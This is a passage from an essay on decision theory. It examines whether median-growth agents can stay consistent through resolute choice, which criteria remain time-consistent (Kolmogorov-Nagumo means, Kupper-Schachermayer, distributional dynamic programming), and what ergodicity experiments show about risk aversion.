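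| Chance of reaching the node | Median of the plan for A | Median of the plan for B | Best plan at the start | Best option at the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 1 | 1 | Tie | B |
| Above 50%, up to 83.3% | 2 | 1 | A | B |
| Above 83.3% | 2 | 3 | B | B |

The agent in the middle row must be resolute to carry out her plan, and Gustafsson's objection applies to her in full. Kendiukhov claims that growth maximisers are naturally resolute. For those who maximise expected log growth, this is true only in the sense that they never want to deviate from their plans, and the claim does not defend maximising the median against Gustafsson's objection.

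The commenter also argued that an agent who gives up separability passes up money, and that this is the same fault as being open to a money pump. That argument is too harsh on the resolute agent. By choosing A, she doubles her wealth for certain instead of taking a 60 per cent chance of tripling it, and she may end up richer or poorer than if she had taken the chance. The sophisticated agent who pays the broker is certain to end up poorer than if she had kept her money and chosen A.

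Scott Garrabrant would reject the demand for a special reason to count unrealised branches. In a comment that Kendiukhov quotes, he claims that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds that their observations rule out, and he thinks they need not stop. His view draws on updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates a whole policy for every possible observation instead of reconsidering after each one. If he is right, the median-growth agent who disregards the 40 per cent branch at the node needs as much justification as the one who counts it. But an agent can care about unrealised branches and still satisfy independence. Another commenter observed that an updateless agent may rank whole policies by a numerical utility, and its choices among policies then satisfy independence. An agent who averages log growth over every branch, realised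 or not, also chooses A, because the unrealised branch adds the same amount to both plans.

### When the plan begins

One commenter disliked resolute choice because it relies on a special time at which the agent fixes her strategy. A textbook decision tree starts at its first node, but a real agent has already faced many risks before she gets there.

Suppose that the median-growth agent entered a lottery just before the tree began, with a 25 per cent chance of multiplying her wealth by 10. If she had won, she would have stopped there. She lost, so she went on to the tree with her wealth still at 1, and has now reached the node.

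| When she fixes her plan | Median of the plan for A | Median of the plan for B | Choice at the node if resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | 2 | 3 | B |
| After the lottery, before the tree | 2 | 1 | A |
| At the node | 2 | 3 | B |

Before the lottery, the plan for B has only a 0.75 × 0.64, or 48 per cent, chance of leaving her wealth at 1, so its median is 3. After she loses the lottery, that chance rises to 64 per cent and the median falls to 1. Her wealth and her options at the node are the same in every row.

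She could reply that she always plans from the earliest possible moment. Machina's view supports this, because a lottery lost years ago is also a risk she has borne. This makes the starting point less arbitrary, but she then has to remember every risk she has ever run, and how she bets today can depend on an old lottery ticket. She might instead plan from the moment she first considers a problem, but then her choice depends on when she happened to hear about it. An agent who maximises expected log growth doesn't have this problem, because she chooses A wherever the plan begins.

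The same problem affects Kendiukhov's answer to Benja Fallenstein, who defends independence by imagining a genie that chooses among complete plans for every possible situation. Kendiukhov objects that the genie views all possible histories from outside time, whereas a real agent makes her decisions in sequence. A commenter replied that an agent who fixes a growth strategy once and for all is doing what the genie does. If it matters that the agent decides in sequence, the resolute growth maximiser has to explain why a plan she chose at one moment should bind her at the others.

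### Options the plan did not foresee

A plan covers only the choices that the agent expects. Suppose the median-growth agent planned to choose A, but at the node she discovers an option E that multiplies her wealth by 2.5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. She could respond in several ways:

- If she keeps to her original plan, she chooses A.
- If she makes a new plan from the node, she chooses B, because the medians are now 2 for A, 3 for B and 2.5 for E.
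- If she follows the plan that she would have made had she known about E, she chooses E. At the start, E would have given her a 54 per cent chance of 2.5, so its median would have been 2.5, compared with 2 for A and 1 for B.

If she keeps to the original plan, she ignores an option she would have preferred from the beginning, but if she makes a new plan, any surprise, however trivial, can release her from the old one. If E had been a worthless option she would never take, discovering it would still have led her to switch from A to B.

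Following the plan she would have made comes closest to resolute choice, but to work out that plan she has to decide how much of her present knowledge to assume her earlier self had. Her earlier self may not have known that options like E existed, or may have thought them very unlikely, and the best plan could differ between the two cases. An expected-log maximiser doesn't need to reconstruct an earlier plan, because she compares expected logs at the node (about 0.69 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.82 for E) and takes E.

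These problems matter less for the money pump than for resolute choice as a general policy. In a money pump, the agent knows about every offer in advance, so a resolute agent can answer the standard argument by planning for every node in the tree she foresees. She may still lack clear guidance in most of the decisions she actually makes.

### Whether an agent can commit herself

Some accounts of resolute choice hold that an agent who adopts a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because someone who has made up her mind can usually still change it. If adopting a plan did remove an option, it would also change the decision tree. The original tree lets the agent choose B at the node, so a device that stops her from choosing B would have to be added as an extra option at the start. A contract or an automatic payment may work as such a device, but the broker was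 charging her a tenth of her wealth for one.

Defenders of resolute choice can answer that it doesn't matter whether the agent could choose B, as long as she will choose A and can predict this when she turns the broker away. Thoma makes this point without assuming that the agent can bind herself. If her ends are outcomes and reason permits several attitudes to risk, she can refuse to pay because she expects to choose A later, even though she will then prefer B. But she needs grounds for that expectation, and if she knows that she has always followed her preferences at the node, she should expect to choose B.

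A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* took a different approach, using a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict her behaviour will take her to town only if she will pay him on arrival. In another commenter's version, the payment is $100 and she values her life at $1 million. Once she is in town, she gains nothing by paying, so if she considers only what is still possible, she won't pay. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. The first commenter concluded that an agent with separable preferences would choose to become one that keeps its commitments if it could, and that separability is therefore unstable.

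The case shows that the ability to commit oneself is worth having, even for an expected-utility maximiser. It doesn't show that the traveller has this ability, or that paying is rational once she is in town. The case also differs from the median-growth tree. The driver's decision depends on whether the traveller is disposed to pay, so that disposition saves her life. In the tree, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the node whatever she is disposed to do there, and resoluteness helps her only because her criterion ranks the options differently before and after the chance event.

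### What an agent can choose

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak connects the dispute with two views of what an agent is. On the time-slice view, an agent is a series of momentary selves. The present self can influence later selves with rewards, penalties or contracts, as it might influence other people, but it cannot choose for them. On the holistic view, the agent is the person who exists over the whole period, and she chooses entire courses of action. Buchak thinks sophisticated choice belongs with the time-slice view and resolute choice with the holistic one.

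Buchak is defending risk-weighted expected utility, her alternative to expected utility theory. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility is the special case in which r(p) = p. Buchak's example is an agent called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p², so each improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability. The median has the same form, with a weight that jumps from 0 to 1 when p exceeds one half.

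Suppose Rhoda faces an Allais choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Her utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.9901, to her, which is less than 1, so she prefers the certain million.

Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the draw falls in the 89 per cent where both options pay $1 million, and to give her a bonus worth 0.005. If the draw falls outside that range, the gamble becomes a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth about 1.65 to her, and she will take it. She foresees that accepting the offer would in effect give her the gamble and the bonus, together worth 0.9951 at the start. As a sophisticated chooser, she therefore refuses the offer and takes the certain million, worth 1. But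 if she had accepted the offer and still taken the million, she would have had 1.005.

Rachael Briggs argued that Rhoda could have taken this better course, because every step of it was in her power. Buchak replies that on the time-slice view there was no moment at which Rhoda could choose the whole course. The earlier Rhoda could accept the offer but could not make the later Rhoda take the million. Buchak compares them to two players in a game who would both prefer a different result but cannot reach it if each does the best she can given what the other will do. The standard view in game theory is that such players are unlucky but not irrational. If Rhoda is instead a single agent who can choose whole courses of action, she can be resolute, accept the bonus and take the million.

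Buchak does not decide between the two views of agency. She and Briggs agree that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and also regards losses of this kind as irrational must reject risk-weighted expected utility, and the same reasoning applies to the median. A defender of median growth can avoid that conclusion by adopting the holistic view, which also fits Kendiukhov's description of an agent who evaluates her whole trajectory at once. But the holistic view does not specify when the agent's plan began. Buchak allows that a resolute agent's strategy may come from her earliest preferences or from a compromise between her preferences at different times. The agent who lost the lottery preferred B before it and A just after it, and the median provides no rule for a compromise between those preferences.

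## Which criteria stay consistent at every step

The dispute over resolute choice concerns agents whose criterion selects one option at the start and another at a later choice node. It does not arise if the criterion selects the same option at both points. Some criteria already do this, but others must be modified first, which may change what the agent is maximising.

### Averages computed in stages

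Suppose someone averages three of five numbers, replaces each of the three with that average, and then averages all five. With the arithmetic or geometric mean, the result is the same as averaging the original five directly, but with the median it can change. For example, the median of 1, 1, 4, 5 and 6 is 4. The median of the first three is 1, and replacing each of them with 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 5 and 6, which has a median of 1.

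An agent who works backwards through a decision tree replaces everything that could still happen after each node with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds equally good. She then evaluates the smaller tree that remains. If her criterion behaves like the median, the value she calculates in stages may differ from the value she gives the whole lottery at the start.

In 1930 the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently worked out which averages survive the detour. Marichal (1998), in *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom*, states their conditions. The average must vary continuously, ignore the order of the numbers, rise whenever any number rises, and equal x when every number is x. Replacing some of the numbers with their own average must leave the overall average unchanged. These conditions hold exactly when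 there is a continuous function f, either always rising or always falling, such that

average of x₁, …, xₙ = f⁻¹((f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))/n).

The theorem does not specify f. Choosing f(x) = x gives the arithmetic mean, f(x) = ln x the geometric mean and f(x) = 1/x the harmonic mean. Bruno de Finetti, who extended the theorem in 1931, observed that the median fails the staged condition. *Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) relates these results to the expected utility theories of Frank Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If the numbers are equally likely outcomes, an increasing f is a utility function and the average is a certainty equivalent.

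### When sure growth adds on

Someone who cares about growth might also require that sure growth add to the value of a gamble. If she is certain to double her wealth before the gamble, the combined value should rise by ln 2. Many consistent criteria fail this test. For example, an agent might have utility w − 1/w, where w is wealth in some fixed unit. With wealth of 1, she is indifferent between accepting and refusing a fair coin toss that doubles or halves her wealth. With wealth of 2, she values the same toss as highly as a sure wealth of 2.31. She can calculate in stages without conflict, but her attitude to a proportional bet depends on how rich she is.

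Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, found every criterion that meets both requirements. They wrote about financial risk, but their theorem applies directly to growth. Let X be the total change in log wealth, W = e^X the final wealth as a multiple of starting wealth, and V(X) the sure log growth that the agent finds equally good. The conditions are as follows:

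- V depends only on the probabilities of the possible values of X.
- The agent can calculate V in stages, and her valuation at a node ignores branches that can no longer occur.
- More growth on every path never lowers V, and any chance of a loss, with no chance of a gain, makes V negative.
- No growth has a value of zero, and sure growth of m adds m to the value.

The theorem also assumes that X is bounded, so ruin is impossible, and that each round can bring fresh randomness of any kind. Under these conditions there is a number k such that

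V(X) = (1/k) ln E[W^k].

As k approaches 0, the formula becomes expected log growth, E[ln W]. For other finite values of k, the agent ranks plans by power utility with risk aversion η = 1 − k. The theorem also allows k = −∞, which means judging a plan by its worst possible result.

The proof starts from very small bets. Suppose a fair coin toss raises or lowers the agent's log wealth by 0.1, and she asks for just enough sure growth to compensate her for the risk. With k = −1, that is about 0.005. Because adding sure growth to a bet raises its value to her by exactly that amount, she asks for the same compensation in every round and at every level of wealth. She is then indifferent to taking any compensated toss, or any series of them with a maximum length, whatever her rule for stopping. With small enough steps, a suitable stopping rule can approximate any bounded lottery over growth, so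 her attitude to very small bets determines her attitude to all the others.

Two flips of the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 illustrate the staged calculation. Each entry is the sure final wealth, as a multiple of starting wealth, that the criterion ranks equal to the lottery.

| Criterion | After heads | After tails | At the start, in stages | At the start, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
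| k = 1 (expected wealth) | 1.575 | 0.630 | 1.103 | 1.103 |
| k = 0 (expected log growth) | 1.423 | 0.569 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| k = −1 | 1.286 | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| k = −∞ (worst case) | 0.900 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Median | 0.900 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.900 |
| Average of the worst half | 0.900 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.630 |

For k = −1, for example, an agent who has thrown heads will end with 2.25 or 0.9. The average of 1/2.25 and 1/0.9 is 0.778, and 1/0.778 is 1.286. Combining 1.286 with 0.514, the corresponding value after tails, in the same way gives 0.735. Applying the calculation directly to all four paths gives the same result.

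The worst-case criterion passes this check even though it violates independence in the milder way. Every other criterion the theorem allows is an expected utility.

Without the condition that adding sure growth to a bet raises its value by the same amount, Kupper and Schachermayer get the wider family V(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for any continuous, strictly increasing u. The theorem then needs stronger regularity conditions. V must be continuous and must rise whenever growth improves with positive probability and never worsens. The agent must also refuse any bet that wins or loses a fixed amount if the chance of winning is low enough.

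Under the formula, the value of total growth over independent rounds is the sum of the values of each round's growth. An agent with any fixed k can therefore choose her stake, as Kelly's gambler does, without considering how many bets remain.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, proved that the restriction to this formula holds with only two rounds, without assuming continuity or any dislike of risk.

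### Planning one step at a time

Computer scientists arrived at the same family by asking which goals an agent can pursue one step at a time. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. If each reward is a change in log wealth, the total reward is total log growth.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, considered an agent that works backwards from the last round, picking in each state the action whose distribution of remaining rewards scores best on some statistic. They asked which statistics always lead this agent to the plan that is best when judged from the start. The agent keeps the whole distribution at every state, so it cannot fail because it discarded information.

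Marthe and colleagues showed that the statistic must have two properties. Mixing a third distribution into two others must not reverse their order, which is a form of independence. Adding the same sure reward to both must not reverse it either, because the agent ignores what it has already collected. Among continuous statistics, only the mean and (1/λ) ln E[e^(λR)] have both properties, where R is the total reward. With log growth as the reward and λ = k, this is Kupper and Schachermayer's formula for finite k. The theorem does not cover quantiles such as the median, because they are not continuous, but Marthe and colleagues note that quantiles also fail the independence property.

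To choose between actions, an agent needs a single number that orders them correctly at every state. Calculating a statistic in stages does not necessarily supply one. For example, an agent following a fixed plan can calculate the variance of its total reward in stages by also tracking the mean, but tracking several numbers does not supply the single number it needs to choose between actions.

The exponential formula fails too if the agent discounts later rewards, because discounting shrinks later gambles and so changes the agent's attitude to their risk. The agent can compensate by using a different λ in each round. A growth maximiser does not need this correction, because log growth adds up without discounting.

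### Recording the past

An investor who wants to at least double her wealth violates the condition about sure rewards. Suppose that in the last round she can either grow her wealth by 25 per cent for certain or take an even chance of doubling it. If she has already gained 60 per cent, the sure growth takes her to her target. If she has gained nothing, only the gamble can get her there. Her best choice therefore depends on her past gains.

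The fix is to include what she needs to remember in the description of her current state. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) do this with the agent's stock, which is a starting figure plus the running total of rewards. They prove that if there are finitely many rounds and no discounting, an agent that knows its stock can maximise, one step at a time, the expected value of any function of the total reward. The chance of passing a threshold is one such expected value. In one of their examples, an agent collects apples and tries to bring its stock as close to zero as possible. It collects three apples when its stock starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2, so the same policy works for both targets.

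Other path scores require different records. If the score depends on a moving benchmark, the agent has to record the benchmark as well as her wealth. If it depends on the worst drawdown, she has to record her wealth, her peak wealth and the worst drawdown so far. With these three numbers, she can compare her options without looking further back. She needs the peak because an investor whose wealth went from $100 to $150 and then to $90 has the same wealth and the same worst drawdown, 40 per cent, as one whose wealth went from $100 to $60 and then to $90. If both now lose 40 per cent, they have $54, but the first is 64 per cent below her peak and the second is 46 per cent below hers.

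Some criteria stay inconsistent even when the agent has a record of the past. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that backward planning can fail unless the criterion has a property they call indifference to mixtures. This property means that if one plan does at least as well as another from every possible starting state, it also does at least as well when chance picks the starting state. Every expected utility has this property, and so do some other criteria, but the median does not. Knowing her past wealth would not help the agent who maximises median growth. She changes her mind at the node because a branch she never lived through is no longer possible.

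Step-by-step planning can also fail when play can go on for ever. In another example from the same paper, an agent wants its total reward to be above zero. In each round it can take a reward of 1 and stop, or take nothing and continue. Discounting makes a later reward smaller but never zero, so the agent meets its goal equally well if it waits one more round, as long as it stops eventually. An agent that plans step by step can therefore wait for ever and end up with nothing. The growth maximiser who always puts off joining a profitable fund makes the same mistake, and recording her past wealth does not prevent it. For discounted rewards, Ávila Pires and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that small changes in the distribution of the total reward make only small changes in its value. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the use of stock to more general ways of discounting.

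Keeping a record of its gains also means the agent must calculate more, because it has to plan for every possible running total. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, suggest an approximation that needs no record. They calculate the best plan for every λ below zero, which is manageable because the best plan changes at only finitely many values of λ. They then choose among these plans using the exponential bound that underlies Stutzer's criterion, which limits the chance of a shortfall. The chosen plan may not minimise that chance.

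### The utility function inside a resolute plan

The resolute agent who maximises median growth has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the node, where she can choose A, which doubles her wealth, or B, which triples it with probability 0.6. She plans to choose A and does so if she reaches the node. At the start, this plan gives her a 60 per cent chance of at least doubling her wealth, against 36 per cent for B. In this tree, she behaves like someone whose utility is 1 if she at least doubles her wealth and 0 otherwise. That person prefers A at the start and still prefers it at the node, where the chances are 100 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B.

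A plan has a median of at least m exactly when its chance of reaching m is above one half. So if m is the highest median available, the plan most likely to reach m has that median. Other plans may share it, in which case they rank equally on the median criterion. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* illustrates the link between threshold probabilities and quantiles with a farmer who fears a poor harvest. She can ask how likely she is to get less than two tons, or how large a harvest she can count on with 90 per cent confidence.

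The target depends on the tree, however. Option D, in the last row below, triples her wealth with probability 0.9 and otherwise halves it.

| Chance of reaching the node | Options there | Highest median | Chance of reaching that median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B | 2 | A 60%, B 36% |
| 90% | A, B | 3 | A 0%, B 54% |
| 60% | A, B, D | 3 | A 0%, B 36%, D 54% |

When the chance of reaching the node rises from 60 to 90 per cent, her target rises from doubling to tripling, and she switches from A to B. An expected-utility maximiser cannot switch, because independence requires the same ranking of A and B in both trees.

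Adding D also raises the target, although A and B have not changed. B is better than A under the new target, but A still has the higher median, 2 against 1. The step function therefore explains which plan she chooses but not how she ranks the plans she rejects.

A similar function lies behind the average of the worst half of outcomes, a measure common in finance. Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt a theorem of Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott which shows that this average equals

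b − 2 × (expected shortfall below b),

for whichever benchmark b makes the expression largest. In the tree with a 60 per cent chance of reaching the node and options A and B, the best plan is A, with b = 2. The expected shortfall is 0.4 and the value is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. An agent who carries out this plan acts like someone who wants to fall as little as possible below twice her starting wealth. She discovers that benchmark only by solving the tree, and another tree may give her a different one.

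### Local utility functions

In 1982, Mark Machina generalised this idea to criteria that violate independence but respond smoothly to small changes in probability. Near any lottery F, such a criterion V ranks small changes approximately as an expected-utility maximiser would with a particular utility function, called the local utility function at F.

Suppose the agent's best plan results in lottery F and another plan results in lottery G. If she followed the other plan with a tiny probability t, V would change by about t times the difference between G and F in expected local utility. If G had higher expected local utility than F, this mixture would be better than F. So if no such mixture is better than F, her best plan also maximises expected local utility at F. An expected-utility maximiser with that local utility function would want to carry out the same plan at every node.

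The argument therefore needs V to be smooth at F, and no mixture of F with another available lottery to be better than F. The second condition holds if the agent can randomise between plans, since F is then the best of the mixtures too, or if her criterion never favours randomising. It may fail for a parent who would like to toss a coin to decide which child gets the car, but has to name one. If she slightly prefers naming her son, she names him, but her local utility function at that choice favours her daughter, because giving the daughter some chance would be an improvement. The median is not smooth, since a tiny change in probability can move it from 2 to 3, so the step function needs the separate argument about targets.

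A criterion that subtracts the variance of log growth from its mean satisfies both conditions. Suppose an agent who uses it has a 50% chance of log growth of 1, and otherwise reaches a node where she chooses between a sure log growth of 0.3 and a fair coin toss for log growth of 1 or 0.

| | Sure growth | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0.5275 | 0.5625 |
| Value at the node | 0.3 | 0.25 |
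| Expected local utility at the node | 0.0975 | 0.1875 |

She plans to toss the coin but would rather take the sure growth once she reaches the node. Her plan produces a lottery with a mean of 0.75, and the local utility of growth x at that lottery is x − (x − 0.75)². Someone who maximised the expected value of this function would toss the coin at the node, as the resolute agent does. If the tree had begun at the node, she would have chosen the sure growth, and the formula would have used 0.3 instead of 0.75.

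Specifying the local utility function therefore requires saying when the plan begins, which is difficult. The agent can avoid this difficulty by permanently adopting one function, such as one based on the aim of doubling her present wealth, but she then maximises expected utility and has given up her original criterion.

### Caring about when uncertainty ends

Another repair is to apply the criterion to one round at a time. In the tree with the 60 per cent chance, the agent first replaces B at the node with its median, 3. She then takes the median of a 60 per cent chance of 3 and a 40 per cent chance of 1, which is also 3, so she plans to choose B and does so. She is now consistent, but she assigns a value of 3 to a plan that leaves her wealth unchanged 64 per cent of the time. She would value the same lottery at 1 if a single draw settled it.

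Kupper and Schachermayer require the value of a lottery to depend only on the probabilities of its final results. Beiglböck and colleagues describe how a wide range of criteria becomes consistent if the value may also depend on when the agent learns those results. Each round can then have its own rule for valuing risk, and the agent combines the rules by working backwards. One such rule values a lottery at the average of the worst half of its results. Applied flip by flip to the coin in the earlier table, it values two flips at 0.36 of starting wealth, but if the agent learns both results at once, it values them at 0.63. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* objects that this procedure usually approximates the agent's original measure poorly and that its results are hard to interpret.

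Agents with the recursive preferences of Kreps and Porteus also work backwards and, as Lawson notes, can care about when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose an agent uses k = −1 for risks resolved in the first round and k = 0 for risks resolved in the second. Having to toss the coin that multiplies her wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 is as good to her as keeping 0.857 of her wealth for certain if the toss is in the first round, and 0.949 if it is in the second. She would therefore pay almost 10 per cent of her wealth to postpone the toss.

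The recursive agent remains consistent because she already uses k = 0 for second-round risks when she makes her plan. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that an agent who applies her current k to all the risks ahead is consistent only if k stays constant. Suppose such an agent is offered a second-round bet that multiplies wealth by 1.6 or 0.65 with equal probability. In the first round, with k = −1, she values it at 0.924 and plans to refuse, but in the second round, with k = 0, she values it at 1.02 and accepts. The recursive agent values it at 1.02 from the start.

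Suppose a broker charges the recursive agent to postpone the coin toss. For any given result, she ends up poorer than if she had refused to pay. Whether the broker has exploited her depends on what she counts as an outcome. If she cares only about final wealth, she has paid for something worthless. If she also cares about how long she has to live with the result, she has bought something she wanted, and her outcomes must include when she learns the result as well as how much money she has.

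## Telling from observed choices whether an agent violates independence

Anyone can calculate whether a stated criterion satisfies the independence axiom. But researchers who study people see only what those people choose, and most choices are consistent with many criteria.

### The choices to compare

To test independence directly, an experimenter changes only C, the prize a person receives if she never has to choose between A and B. If her choice between A and B changes, she has violated the axiom, unless she is indifferent and picks at random. To rule out indifference, the experimenter can add a few cents to the option she rejected and see whether she still rejects it.

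An experiment could settle whether growth maximisers behave as Kendiukhov describes, ranking A and B differently depending on the dynamics of C. Before a coin toss, people would choose which of two additive gambles, A or B, they want if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they would receive C, which would be a fixed wage for one group and a fund with compounding returns for the other. If the groups chose differently between A and B, the dynamics of C would have changed their ranking.

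An agent can take different risks in different environments without violating independence. The traveller who needed $110 for a ticket bet differently when gains compounded, but her utility function stayed the same.

Sequential behaviour requires more comparisons. The table gives the answers of three agents who maximise the median and one who maximises expected log wealth. Each faces the earlier median-growth tree, where A doubles the agent's wealth for certain and B triples it with probability 0.6.

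| Question | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute | Log maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, with no tree around them? | B | B | B | A |
| Which plan, if she must bind herself before chance moves? | A | A | A | A |
| Which option at the node, if nothing binds her? | B | B | A | A |
| Will she pay a small fee in advance to be bound to A? | No | Yes | No | No |

If an agent's first two answers differ, she violates independence, provided that she treats a two-stage lottery like a single draw with the same overall probabilities. If her second and third answers differ, she is dynamically inconsistent, and if her first and third differ, she violates separability. An observer who saw only that she kept to her plan could not tell whether she was a resolute agent or a log maximiser. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) gives exact conditions for a set of choices to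 fit naive choice, and others for it to fit sophisticated choice, so data can rule out either.

The way an experiment pays its participants can undermine these tests. Many experiments ask each person dozens of questions and pay for a few chosen at random. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, explain that this places each question inside a larger decision tree. The other questions then become a component shared by every option, and someone who violates independence may answer differently than she would if the question stood alone. They avoided this by giving each person a single paid task, which is expensive because each person supplies only one paid choice.

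*How common is the common-ratio effect?* reports Graham Loomes's argument that mistakes can also look like violations. If an experimenter divides the chances of winning in both options by four, the difference in expected utility shrinks by the same factor, and people make more errors when that difference is small. If everyone prefers the safe option, errors can move the share who choose it towards one half, but a share well below one half needs another explanation.

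### Experiments on wealth dynamics

Three experiments compare people's choices when gains add up with their choices when gains compound. Meder, Rabe and colleagues ran the first in Copenhagen (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2019). Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues ran a simpler version in Brussels (*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, 2022), and Skjold and colleagues reused the Copenhagen design with a larger sample. The table gives estimates of η, a measure of risk aversion that is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility.

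| Experiment | People analysed | Choices under each dynamic | Payment | η when gains add up | η when gains compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 18 | 312 | Ten random outcomes each day | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Brussels | 81 | 40 | Prizes for the six highest totals | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Skjold and colleagues | 58 | 160 | In proportion to final wealth | 0.10 | 1.06 |

In an experiment in Copenhagen, participants started each of two days with 1,000 kroner, about $155. They watched abstract images change their wealth, each image by a fixed amount on one day and by a fixed factor on the other. They then chose repeatedly between two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two of the images. They did not see the results of the gambles, and at the end of the day the experimenters applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to their wealth.

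Estimated risk aversion rose in all 18 participants when gains compounded, by an average of 1.00, as the growth criterion predicts. Meder and colleagues also ran a check that did not depend on fitting a utility function, using the 25 choices a day on which linear and logarithmic utility implied different gambles. Participants took the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time when gains compounded and 49 per cent when they added up. Their behaviour clearly changed, but on these choices they showed no preference for the linear option when gains added up.

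Skjold and colleagues answered several criticisms of that design. They registered their analysis in advance and showed participants their wealth throughout, updating it after every choice. Participants received 500 kroner for taking part, plus up to 5,000 kroner more (500 on average). The 95 per cent interval for η was −0.08 to 0.27 when gains added up and 0.66 to 1.46 when they compounded, and every participant's estimate was higher in the second case. People who were more cautious than others when gains added up also tended to be more cautious when they compounded (correlation 0.44).

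The Brussels participants were economics students, who saw the amounts or factors in plain numbers. The two gambles in each pair had the same expected value but different variances, so the growth criterion is indifferent between them when gains add up and favours the safer one when they compound. About half the students saw a clock that counted up beside each question but did nothing else. The clock made no difference to their choices when gains added up. According to Vanhoyweghen's own account, when gains compounded, students with the clock chose the safer gamble significantly more often than those without it, who were close to indifferent.

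This experiment provides weaker evidence for growth maximisation than the other two. It compares hurried with unhurried students, and the unhurried ones did not favour the gamble with the higher growth rate. The prizes also rewarded rank, so a student who cared only about winning a prize should have maximised her chance of finishing in the top six, which can require more risk than maximising growth. Both groups competed for the same prizes, so the prizes alone do not explain the difference between the groups, but they make it hard to infer what either group wanted from wealth.

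None of the three experiments tests independence, because none varied a shared component while keeping A and B fixed. Observing more choices under one dynamic would not help. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) designs an experiment to pick out a growth maximiser among simulated agents, and it treats the growth maximiser as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is the ergodicity transformation.

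### Expected utility over the final payment

Skjold and colleagues compare the growth criterion with a fixed utility function that each person applies to one choice at a time. Doctor and colleagues had objected to the same comparison in the Copenhagen experiment, arguing that expected utility should apply to the final payment because that was all participants received.

Suppose a woman has 1,000 points and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her final total. Gains add up, and she is sure to collect another 9,000 points in later rounds whatever she does now. Her utility for holding x points now is ln(x + 9,000), which is almost linear for gambles of a few hundred points. An observer who ignored the later rounds would estimate her η as 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. If gains compounded instead, later rounds would multiply whatever she had, and the same observer would estimate an η of 1. Her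 utility function would appear to change with the dynamics, although it had stayed the same.

Meder and colleagues accept that an agent who plans for final wealth can seem to change her utility function, but deny that their participants could have planned this way. The participants did not know how many or which gambles they would face, or which outcomes would count, and each round had more than 600 possible continuations. In the setting they considered, looking two rounds ahead would lower a log maximiser's apparent η only from 1 to about 0.98, and looking four rounds ahead would lower it to about 0.95.

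The woman with 9,000 points to come, however, needs only a rough idea of her later gains, which she can form without searching a tree. For Copenhagen, a better answer is that few outcomes counted. The most favourable gambles won 428 kroner or lost 107, an average gain of about 160. Even if nine other outcomes had all come from such gambles, they would have added only about 1,440 kroner on average. For someone with 1,000 kroner, the same calculation gives an apparent η of about 0.4 (ignoring the limits on payment), still well above the estimate of 0.15. Uncertainty about the later gains would make a log maximiser more cautious and raise the apparent η further.

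In the 2026 experiment, every round affected the payment, so expected later gains could have mattered more. But a log maximiser who anticipated those gains should have become more cautious during the session. If the woman collects her 9,000 points evenly, halfway through she has 5,500 and expects 4,500 more, so her apparent η has risen to 0.55. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift between the two dynamics in both halves of the choices. This is evidence against careful planning for the final payment, although they also intervened to keep wealth within a range, which makes the comparison less clear.

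Doctor and colleagues offer another explanation, based on ambiguity. People often become more cautious when they don't know the probabilities of their final payments, and compounded results are harder to foresee than sums. This explains why caution rises when gains compound, but not why the estimates fall so close to 0 and 1. Displaying wealth after every choice reduced the ambiguity but didn't remove it, because participants still had to predict the effects of later gambles.

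In an appendix, Lawson raises a problem with testing independence on wealth alone. Agents who have a utility function over whole sequences of payments, and satisfy independence for lotteries over those sequences, may still violate it for lotteries over final wealth, as the economist Jan Mossin pointed out in 1969.

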